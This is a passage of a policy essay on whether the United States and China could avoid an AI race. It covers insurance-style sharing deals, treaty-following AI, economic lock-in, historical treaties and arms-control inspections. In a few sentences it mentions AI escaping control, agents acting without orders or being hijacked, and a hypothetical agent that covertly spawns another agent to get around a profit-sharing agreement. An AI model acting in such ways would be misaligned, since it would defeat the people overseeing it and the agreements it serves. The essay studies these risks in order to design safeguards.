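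A state's behaviour when it is far ahead can also help show whether it fears losing or wants the prize itself. Fear of losing should fade as the lead grows, so a state that keeps cutting safety with no rival close behind probably wants the prize. But a project that begins out of fear can acquire other purposes, as the Manhattan Project did. Einstein said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the United States carried out its first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. It was still at war with Japan, so the race with Germany wasn't its only motive.

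Offers of inspection can also help reveal a government's intentions. A government that wants assurance should be willing to let the other side check its largest AI projects in return for the same access, while one that hopes to cheat will want to inspect without being inspected. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a government might turn inspectors away only to protect military secrets.

Accidents will test Tan's argument. If both governments delay risky projects after a serious incident, they are probably responding to the shared danger and can still step back. If they express alarm but carry on at the same speed, each may have concluded that the other won't stop, or they may simply want to win. Someone would have to offer them a verifiable pause to find out which explanation is right.

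The best evidence about China would be how it used a larger supply of chips. If Chinese companies used them mostly to serve customers at home, the case that China is pursuing adoption would be much stronger. If the government gathered the chips and the best researchers into a few secret projects to train the largest possible models, it would be hard to deny that China was racing, though perhaps only because it expected the United States to race.

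## Whether it is easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead

Governments that can't tell whether a rival is racing might still agree to share the gains from the race. The research organisation Forethought compares such a deal to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, the United States and China could each promise to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them.

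A sharing deal would reduce the fear of losing, which is one of the main obstacles to joint restraint, though it wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

### What the gamble is worth

Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought also assumes that each state values resources on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a certain 100 units. An even split would give each state 5,000 units, fifty times those 100.

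Let p be the American chance of winning. The gamble is worth 4p to the United States, the same as a certain 10^(4p) units, and 4(1 − p) to China. An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which is worth about 3.7 (the logarithm of 5,000). The United States therefore accepts an even split if 4p is no more than 3.7, which means a chance of winning of up to about 92%. The same limit applies to China, so p must be at least about 8%. Outside that range, the favourite would rather gamble than take half, but it would still accept a larger share.

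The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each state receives the least it would accept. The last column below shows what each state would get if they divided that surplus equally.

| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | US and Chinese shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 6,989 and 3,011 |
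| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 8,154 and 1,846 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,560 and 440 |

Forethought shows that both states should expect the surplus to shrink, even if one is already ahead and might lose its lead. Suppose the American chance is 80%, which gives a surplus of 8,409, and the next piece of news is equally likely to raise the chance to 95% or lower it to 65%. The average has to stay at 80%, because if the states could predict which way the news would go, they would already have changed their estimate. After the news, the surplus will be either 3,689 or 9,577. The average of these, 6,633, is below 8,409 because the surplus falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they even out.

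The state favoured to lead may still want to wait, because delay tends to improve its bargaining position. The weaker side loses from delay, so it can offer the favourite a bigger share now and still be better off than if it waited. Forethought concludes that both sides do best by agreeing as early as possible.

The example gives less reason to hurry than that suggests. Suppose the two states start level and wait to agree until one of them has a 90% chance of winning. Each has an even chance of ending up with 6,989 or 3,011 units. It values that gamble the same as a certain 4,587 units, only 8% less than the 5,000 it could have had at the start. If they wait until one has a 99% chance, the loss is 59%. The insurance argument alone therefore only requires states to agree before the odds become extreme, but an intelligence explosion could take the odds from fairly even to extreme within months.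 A late agreement may also be harder for other reasons, such as resistance from industries that have come to depend on AI.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The benefit of insurance depends mostly on the logarithmic scale. If states value every unit equally, an even chance of 10,000 units is worth 5,000 to each of them, the same as an even split, so they gain nothing from insurance.

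*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a simple way to compare these attitudes. For each state, an equal agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the state's chance of winning otherwise, the state prefers the agreement when V × (1 − q) × p is less than 1. In Forethought's example, V is 4 divided by 3.7, or about 1.08. A state that values each unit of resources equally would have a V of at least 2, and the paper picks 1.5 as a reasonable compromise. The table shows the range of odds at which both states accept an equal agreement.

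| Value of winning (V) | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 8–92% | Any odds | Any odds |
| 1.5 | 33–67% | 26–74% | 17–83% |
| 2 | Only 50% | 44–56% | 38–62% |

A state with an 80% chance of winning would therefore still join if V were 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe were above 17%. If the risk were lower, the weaker state could offer the stronger one better terms. But the last two columns assume the agreement removes the risk of catastrophe. A deal that only divides the winnings wouldn't do that, so it would have to come with safety rules or a slower pace.

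Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the deal look better than it is, as the paper on hardware guarantees concedes, because most states would rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system. Defeat may also be milder than Forethought assumes, because the winner would still have to turn its technology into wealth and power, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out. States that expect to survive defeat in reasonable shape have less need to insure against it. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner had 9,000, for example, the favourite would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 73%, even on the logarithmic scale.

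The examples so far assume that both states agree on the odds, but real governments may each expect to win. On the logarithmic scale this hardly matters. Both states could put their own chance at 90%, though they can't both be right, and both would still accept half. If V is 1.5 and there is no risk of catastrophe, the deal fails if each thinks its chance is above 67%. If states value every unit equally and each puts its chance at 70%, each would demand 7,000 of the 10,000 units. Trump's talk of being ahead and Chinese commentators' confidence that America can't hold China back suggest that such overconfidence is a real obstacle.

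Secrets make agreement harder. An insurer worries that the people keenest to buy a policy know something it doesn't, and a government that receives a generous offer may likewise conclude that its rival's best project has just failed. It then demands more or walks away. Uncertainty therefore helps only when both governments share it and know that they share it. When each government simply doesn't know how far the other has progressed, they are more likely to make the miscalculations that Sarah Kreps fears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

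### Why the winner might break the deal

While the race is open, each state has some reason to keep to an even split, because breaking it gains 5,000 units if the attempt succeeds and loses 4,999 if it fails. On the logarithmic scale, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 92%. With a V of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 74%. But a state that has pulled decisively ahead is almost certain to succeed and has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation, so the agreement would fail just when the losing state needed its share.

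States that are behind might reasonably worry that a leader would go back on its promises as its lead grew, according to *Treaty-Following AI*, which examines how AI agents could help states keep agreements. Stronger states have broken promises to weaker ones before. *Law-Following AI 3* notes that Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory after the Soviet collapse in exchange for security assurances, which Russia later violated.

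Even odds have another drawback. Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to race is strongest between near-equals. A binding deal is therefore most valuable at that point, but an unenforceable one is also hardest to keep then.

A smaller promise would be easier to keep. Suppose the winner only has to leave the loser 1% of everything. Each state then faces an even gamble between 9,900 units and 100, which on the logarithmic scale is worth as much as a certain 995 units. That is almost ten times what the race is worth without a deal. A guarantee of 10% raises the figure to 3,000. The winner gives up much less than it would under an even split, so it has less to gain by cheating. A small guarantee is the most realistic version of the idea, but the states would still race for the other 90% or 99%, so it would have to support an agreement on safety rather than replace one.

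Forethought's main remedy is matched growth, in which the two states expand in proportion to each other so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely. Each would also retaliate against small violations before they became large. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The states might also stay vulnerable to sabotage by each other, as under MAIM, so that a cheater would need a much larger lead to break the deal safely.

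Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is high enough, the companies restrain themselves without any government. The follower races until it catches up, and the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of the safety research until either the research or its rival catches up. But if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint is harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, growing at a matched pace would require each government to know what the other's developers have built but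 not yet released. It would also require the leader to wait for the follower, which would be difficult for a government that says it wants to win.

### Using AI to hold states to their word

Advanced AI could in principle let a state bind itself to an agreement. Forethought describes systems that would retaliate against a breach even after the state's leaders had lost the will to, like the Cold War idea of an automatic nuclear response. A state could also install systems that would damage it if it broke the agreement. Or the two states could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. Forethought hopes that designers could make such a force tamper-proof and easy to inspect, since it might be possible to check an AI's motives, whereas human police can be bribed or captured.

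Nobody knows how to do this yet. After the attack on Hugging Face, no government is likely to give control of an army to AI systems that might also act without orders. Each state would also have to convince the other that its system would carry out the threat, which brings back the problem of secrecy.

A less dramatic proposal is to build AI agents that follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that such agents could reassure other states with less intrusive inspections than most agreements need. They are proposed partly because ordinary agents could make cheating easier, since an AI agent has no career to protect and is less likely than an official to leak an illegal order. *Law-Following AI 3* describes a case in which two companies agree to split their profits, and one company's AI agent sets up another agent that quietly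 earns money elsewhere and posts cheques directly to the shareholders. Law-following agents and a neutral inspector would make such tricks harder.

States could still cheat if they used treaty-following agents. Attackers can hijack agents, and developers can't yet make them obey every constraint reliably. A government could also keep a second set of agents without the restriction, or give the job to people. Treaty-following agents look most useful for routine obligations, where a state mainly wants to prove good faith, and are least useful against a government that has decided to seize everything.

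Stronger enforcement can make an agreement less stable. The paper on hardware guarantees considers AI chips with a tamper-resistant component that could either prove what the chip is doing or block forbidden uses. If the chips block forbidden uses, a state that found a way to unlock its own could race ahead while its rival's stayed locked. If the chips only report what they are doing, both states can abandon the agreement as soon as one is caught, so the cheater's chance of winning stays closer to 50%. However, the agreement could then collapse very quickly, since both states would have plenty of unrestricted chips ready to use.

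Sharing the technology might avoid some of these problems. An article in Lawfare points out that a promise to share the best models isn't credible on its own, because a state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. It proposes a joint American and Chinese laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else. In a forum discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the commenter OscarD suggested that the two countries build a single superintelligence together. Each might accept this because it believes a fair process of moral reflection would favour its own political system, so their disagreement would make a deal easier.

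Michael Dickens replied that countries willing to cooperate that closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it would be safe. He is right to put safety first, because a guaranteed share is worthless if the AI escapes control. But a permanent halt would leave each state in Forethought's example with the 10 units it has today, which it values less than the gamble. A sharing deal therefore fits better with a pause than with a permanent ban.

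### Agreeing before anyone understands the terms

Uncertainty about the future makes a deal possible, but it also makes the deal easy to get wrong. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* separates three difficulties: negotiators don't know which future will come about, they can't list all the possible futures, and the one they get may be unlike anything they have experienced. Insurance handles the first difficulty well and the other two badly. O'Keefe cites a business that signed a long rental contract for neon signs before wartime restrictions on night lighting made the signs useless.

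Forethought takes the danger of unwise early deals seriously. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. A government could similarly trade away something before learning its value. Early terms can also last a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

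A deal that divided future resources between the United States and China could also leave very little for the rest of the world, where about four-fifths of people live.

The best reply is that waiting doesn't keep the question open either, because a state that wins outright decides everything by itself, whatever others conclude on reflection. Forethought thinks that if even two political systems survive, people could compare them and perhaps leave one for the other. OscarD is less sure that a divided future would be better, because the two powers might threaten or fight each other. Still, a deal that preserves both powers leaves more people able to correct its mistakes.

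An expiry date would limit the damage from bad terms. Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But if one state is much stronger when the term ends, it can dictate the next deal, and both may race beforehand to become the stronger one. Draft AI treaties that let members leave at short notice have the same weakness. An expiry date suits the details of a deal much better than it suits the guarantee to the loser, which is useless unless it outlasts the race.

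The parties could also agree to cancel the deal if a later AI model, chosen in advance, found that they had badly misjudged it given what they knew at the time. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from bad luck, since the loser of any gamble wishes it had chosen differently. The clause would be meant to protect states from their own ignorance, but the winner would have a strong incentive to call its promise a mistake and use the clause to escape it. The winner might also appeal to treaty law, which already has a doctrine that can release states when circumstances change dramatically, as they certainly would if one state gained an overwhelming lead in AI.

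O'Keefe's solution is for the parties to bind themselves now to accept certain later decisions, within standards they set in advance. In the forum discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people or wiser AI to work out the terms. Agreeing only on principles leaves too much to later decisions, because whoever is strongest by then may choose who interprets the principles. It would be sounder to fix a few minimum guarantees now that states already understand well enough to judge, such as each state's continued independence and a small share of the gains, and negotiate the rest later.

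### Signs that the odds are still open

The size of a lead is little help in estimating the odds that the leader will stay ahead without an estimate of how long the race will last. Suppose the American lead of about seven months mentioned earlier drifts at random, with an illustrative standard deviation of six months over one year. The United States would then have about an 88% chance of still being ahead if the race ended after one year, 72% if it ended after four years, and 65% if it ended after nine. The same lead could therefore leave plenty of room for a deal or hardly any, depending on how long the race is expected to last.

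If followers kept catching up, especially with fewer chips or new methods, that would show that either side could still win. The most worrying sign would be a leader whose unreleased models were improving faster and faster because AI was doing the research, while its rival's were not. Outsiders comparing public models could miss this, so any judgement about the odds needs some access to what developers use internally. It would also help if technical experts from both countries, looking at the same evidence, gave similar estimates of who would win. If each group was sure its own side would win, there would be little shared uncertainty on which to base an agreement.

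The follower could also test the leader directly by asking for a small guarantee instead of an even split. A leader that refused half might be bargaining, but one that also refused to promise its rival 1%, in a form both could check, would probably be refusing because it no longer thought it could lose.

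## Whether growing economic stakes make agreement harder

Even if neither country pulls decisively ahead, industries may come to depend on frontier AI before governments agree to limit it. Many people conclude that institutions must be built before that happens. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted governments and companies to start building institutions immediately. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

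The signatories were mainly concerned with jobs and living standards, but a treaty on frontier AI faces the same timing problem. Once companies, investors and workers count on AI's continued progress, they would lose out if it stopped, and they can press their government to reject a treaty.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This problem is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) calls the first half of the dilemma an information problem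 and the second a power problem. Governments sometimes act too early and sometimes too late. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) contrasts American limits on stem-cell research in 2001, which set the country's scientists back, with two decades of inaction on social media.

The legal scholar Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the defenders of a technology tend to organise first because its benefits usually come quickly and go to particular people, while its harms come later and fall on everyone. For example, an AI company can estimate what a one-year pause would cost it, but nobody can identify the people the pause would save.

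*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable. Late control often works. Parson reviews about 40 years of environmental and safety rules and finds that many arrived late and then caught up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they cleaned them up. People who wanted controls often lost the first fight or two, but growing pollution made the harm harder to deny, and engineers found cheaper ways to reduce it. Parson counts this as success only if nature doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. Governments might catch up with AI-assisted fraud in the same way, but not with a system that had already escaped control.

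Parson also finds good results for nuclear power and civil aviation, although nobody can fully analyse their risks in advance. Competent organisations run the equipment, and hardly anyone objects to strict safety rules. Frontier AI also has a small number of capable organisations, but there is no such consensus on safety rules. In the 1970s, biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. They then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Public funding gave governments strong influence over that research, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI research and expect to earn the money back.

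Collingridge advised keeping options open. He preferred many small units of production to a few huge ones, because a society that relies on very expensive infrastructure finds it hard to change course. The huge data centres that frontier AI needs are what he warned against, although their size also makes compliance with an agreement easier to check.

### How near-term profits change the race

Stafford and Trager model how the income from ordinary AI affects a race towards a much bigger prize. In the July 2022 draft of *The IAEA Solution*, two states, a leader and a follower, each decide in every period whether to do research. Research costs 1, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. In each later period, a discovery earns the leader α if only the leader has it, or each state α/2 if both do. Any discovery may also be the last one needed for what they call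 transformative AI. The race then ends, and in every later period the winner receives a prize and the loser incurs a penalty.

Suppose the follower is so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning. It will still do research if repeating the leader's old discoveries pays for itself. In the paper's main numerical example, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and does an expected 0.25 of accident damage to each state. Future income loses 5% of its value with each period of waiting, so 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 19 today. The follower's research therefore earns 0.4 × 19 × α/2, or 3.8α, and costs it 1.25. It is worthwhile when:

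3.8α > 1.25, so α > 0.33

Below that level, a follower that falls far enough behind gives up without any agreement. Above it, the follower keeps going even when it can't win, and preventing a race gets harder.

| Income from ordinary AI | What can prevent a race |
|---|---|
| Low | A wide enough gap, sometimes without any deal |
| Middling | A deal, if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow |
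| Very high | Nothing |

The example sets α at 0.9, in the middle range. A follower only one discovery behind refuses a deal because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three or more discoveries ahead refuses because it has little to fear. Both accept only when the gap is exactly two. More damaging accidents make agreement easier, because a leader that fears the follower's accidents will accept a deal to prevent them even when it is far ahead.

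The model therefore supports the claim that growing profits make agreement harder, but only for profits from ordinary AI. Raising the stakes of the final race can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader refused a deal at every gap, because the smaller penalty no longer gave it enough reason to agree.

In one possible deal, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, so the follower could still rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing. If the leader paid cash instead, the gap would widen until the leader no longer needed to pay, and a follower that saw this coming would refuse to stop. A single payment in advance doesn't work either, because the follower could take the money and continue its research. Sharing discoveries works where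 payments fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

The deal can work without perfect inspections. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret but sometimes has no reason to, because it would have to pay for the research and an accident could reveal it. Stafford and Trager consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a real example of such a bargain, since countries without nuclear weapons won a promise of civilian nuclear technology under it.

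The deal has a serious limitation for anyone worried about loss of control, because the leader still goes on to build transformative AI. In the model, this counts as a victory, and only the discoveries along the way cause accidents. Sharing would also be harder with AI than with nuclear technology, because a general-purpose AI system that runs a factory may also help to design its own successor, whereas a power station can't explode like a bomb. The United States is doing roughly the opposite of the policy that the model supports, by withholding chips from China without offering anything in return for restraint.

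China has probably passed the point at which a distant follower gives up. Its companies earn money by catching up, even if they never reach the frontier first, and its government wants AI used throughout the economy. If so, only a deal could stop the race in this model, and the United States would want one only if its lead were small enough.

### Earlier agreements and when the money arrived

Governments have made agreements before an industry existed, while companies were still hoping for one, and long after one had grown large.

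| Agreement | Commercial interest at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Little prospect of mining | Still in force, but it left mining for later |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Communications satellites | More than 100 members |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Only hopes of mining | No major space power joined |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | Companies exploring, no commercial mines | Governments rewrote them in 1994 |
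| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A large, established industry | Ended nearly all production of the main chemicals |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Traces of gas, no profitable deposits | Still in force |

Antarctica fits the claim well. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, explains that mining there looked hopeless in 1959 because the known deposits were poor and the costs enormous. That year, twelve governments signed a treaty that set aside their territorial disputes and left out mining. In 1973 a research ship found traces of ethane and methane in the Ross Sea. In 1977 the members agreed that nobody would explore or mine while they worked out the rules.

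The governments that run the Antarctic Treaty finished a convention in 1988 that would have allowed some mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to join it and proposed a ban instead. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, negotiators then agreed on a ban in just under a year. The ban has no expiry date. From 2048 any of these governments can call a conference to review it, but they can't lift it unless binding rules on mining are in place. Governments gave up the hope of profit even though it had grown since 1959. However, they had no mines to close, and experts in the 1980s still thought the deposits weren't worth exploiting.

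The Outer Space Treaty also came early. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, and 116 states have joined it (Secure World Foundation, 2025). The Moon Agreement tried to go further by making the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind". Its negotiators responded sensibly to the Collingridge dilemma by agreeing on the principle and leaving the detailed rules until mining was "about to become feasible" (Multinational Monitor, 1980).

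American companies fought the treaty anyway. United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, bought newspaper advertisements accusing the treaty's supporters of "socializing the moon", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. The L-5 Society, a group of would-be space colonists, hired a lobbyist who had represented the mining company Kennecott Copper. Two senior senators asked the State Department to reconsider, and President Carter ordered a review, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. The United States never joined. The hope of profit was enough to defeat the agreement, even though nobody had yet made money from mining the Moon.

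The seabed rules ran into similar trouble. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention would have capped production and made mining companies hand over technology to an international mining enterprise. The United States refused to sign, and several other industrial countries stayed out. Maas cites these rules as an example of international lawyers acting too soon. In 1994 governments dropped both provisions, and most industrial countries then joined. Commercial mining still hadn't started, which probably made the compromise easier. But the United States has never ratified the convention, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

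The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that agreement can come late. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades, for use in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Producers resisted limits for years, but in 1986 the largest, DuPont, backed international limits. The next year governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

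DuPont could afford to change sides because it expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies could keep selling their existing models under a pause, but those models wouldn't match their successors the way new coolants matched CFCs. Governments also didn't expect CFCs to bring them military dominance. Climate change may be a closer comparison, because fossil fuels had no cheap substitute for a long time. Chesterman notes that action on climate change remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement.

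The claim that institutions must be in place before economic stakes grow is too strong. The Moon Agreement and the first seabed rules failed despite an early start, and states agreed to the Montreal Protocol even though it affected a large industry. An agreement's terms seem to matter as much as its timing. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties succeeded by requiring governments to refrain from certain activities, while the Moon and seabed rules failed when they raised the question of who would get the profits. Six cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that the United States and China would find it easier to ban a dangerous kind of AI that nobody sells yet than to agree on how to divide the wealth from AI.

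### The stakes in late 2026

The economic stakes in AI now look more like those in CFCs than those in Antarctica in 1959. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that China's AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2025, with growth of more than 30% expected in 2026. In November 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Those commitments equal about 70 years of revenue at that rate. A company in this position depends on growth it hasn't achieved yet, so a limit on frontier AI would hurt it far more than one would expect from its current sales.

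Employment has changed much less. When researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated their figures in August 2026, they found no widespread loss of jobs but a growing gap among young workers. An earlier version of the study had shown a 16% relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The gap is now 19%. That is serious for people starting their careers, but most voters haven't felt it. The companies and investors who would lose from a limit already know who they are, as Parson would expect.

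Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. In 2026 some of them went further than that. Görgen describes how the heads of three leading American companies each published a plan in June and July:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory outside tests for the largest models, with legal power to block a release, on the model of aviation safety.
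- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body funded by the industry to receive new models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, led by Washington, that would set standards and make access to the technology depend on accepting them.

Görgen objects that these institutions were designed by the companies they would regulate. As he describes them, none of the three plans would have stopped frontier AI development, though Amodei called for a slower pace that autumn.

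The AI industry is also funding both sides of the debate over regulation in American elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports such rules. A divided industry is easier to regulate than a united one, and DuPont's change of position shows how much one large company can matter. But a company may also support rules because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them.

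Governments have acquired their own economic stakes in AI. Görgen describes an American system in which the regulator can also become a shareholder in the companies it regulates. If the US government owned part of an AI company, it would lose money by slowing that company down. The Chinese government is already the main promoter of AI in China, so it doesn't need lobbyists to persuade it that the technology is valuable.

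### How disruption could help

Economic disruption may have to come before states agree. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. When governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, before any comparable shock, he saw neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. He adds that worries about cybersecurity seemed to be changing this by mid-2026, after Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model.

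In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects something similar from job losses. AI that could replace office workers would hurt a large, fairly wealthy and politically active group. Once that happened, governments would consider drastic measures that nobody can seriously propose today. He also thinks governments would know more by then about what to regulate.

But Leicht fears the policies that such a moment might produce. Angry voters could push through crackdowns that miss the real danger. Countries without access to the best AI might see their economies fail and turn to force. Officials might face so many warnings at once that they miss the one that matters. He therefore wants people to prepare for job losses, widen access to AI and help governments understand the technology, and to leave detailed rules on superintelligence until later. His advice assumes that years will pass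 between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, there may be no calm period for writing those rules.

Job losses also don't lead naturally to a treaty. A government could respond with unemployment benefits, a tax on AI companies or a ban on replacing certain workers, and keep racing to build more advanced AI. It might even race harder if voters believed that a foreign rival would otherwise take the remaining jobs. A serious accident would show the need for limits more directly, because people could see which kind of AI had caused it.

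Even if a crisis makes governments want an international AI agency, they will need one that is ready to act. Maas notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took about a decade to take on a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments did not significantly strengthen its inspection powers until 1997. A new AI agency would probably have much less time. Governments could set up a small one now, train its inspectors and agree on what it would measure, then give it real authority when an accident or a wave of layoffs made that possible. This would cost companies very little today, so they would have less reason to fight it.

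### Evidence that the chance is closing

Governments could still follow the example of the Antarctic Treaty's members, who agreed in 1977 to hold off on extracting resources at the first hint that there might be any. For AI, they would have to choose capabilities that no company yet relies on for income. Fully automated AI research is the most important and most urgent candidate, because developers already use AI heavily in their research. Once a company's product schedule depends on systems that improve themselves, a ban would take away something the company already has.

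The sources of AI companies' income will matter more than the total. If most of their income comes from models they have already built, they could survive a pause, and some might welcome not having to pay to train new ones. Agreement would probably be harder if lenders and investors needed each new model to be much better than the last to get their money back. It would be harder still if pension funds and government budgets came to depend on the same improvements, because ordinary voters would then share the loss.

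Lobbying should show the change early. Companies that support rules in general will at some point face a bill that would delay their own next model, and their response will be better evidence of their support than anything their executives have written. Anthropic has already chosen to delay one training run. If it sells shares to the public, its share price could reflect how much investors think each further delay would cost.

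## What arms control does and does not show

Even a government willing to accept the economic losses from a pause would want proof that its rival had paused too. Rival states have had the same problem with weapons for at least a century and have seldom solved it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is partly because inspections open enough to prove that a state is complying can also show its enemies how to attack it, and the same reason applies to AI.

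### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could let its rival inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did no harm, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The rival would notice any violation at once and could respond just as well as it could without a deal. Until then, both sides would save the cost of arming.

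In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. A secret programme costs k in each period and has a chance λ of producing the weapon, which is worth G. Keeping to the deal is worth S, and the watching state has a chance τ of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving aside the lower value of later gains, the first state complies when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

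The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating, and the left side is what it expects to lose, since the rewards of the deal end if it is caught or once it has the weapon. Suppose k is 1, G is 50 and S is 10. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it, and this rises to about 88% if the chance of success is 20%.

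Openness also has an upper limit. Suppose inspections that caught more than 60% of violations would reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. Any detection rate between 33% and 60% would work for the slower programme, but no rate would work for the faster one.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials worry that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

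States can do without inspections when they can check each other's compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such huge ships. They failed to limit aircraft, which came from factories that could also make civilian planes. Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

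A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is used for, as with an aircraft factory. An inspector who goes inside gets close to customers' data, perhaps military work, and the model's *weights*, which are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could see an American missile but not take it. The inspector might also learn how to sabotage the site.

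Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors and more open societies would make deals easier. But a rival's spies can infiltrate a neutral inspection body, as happened in Iraq. Sensors look more promising for AI, if they can measure how much computing a site does without reading the model weights.

### The Baruch Plan

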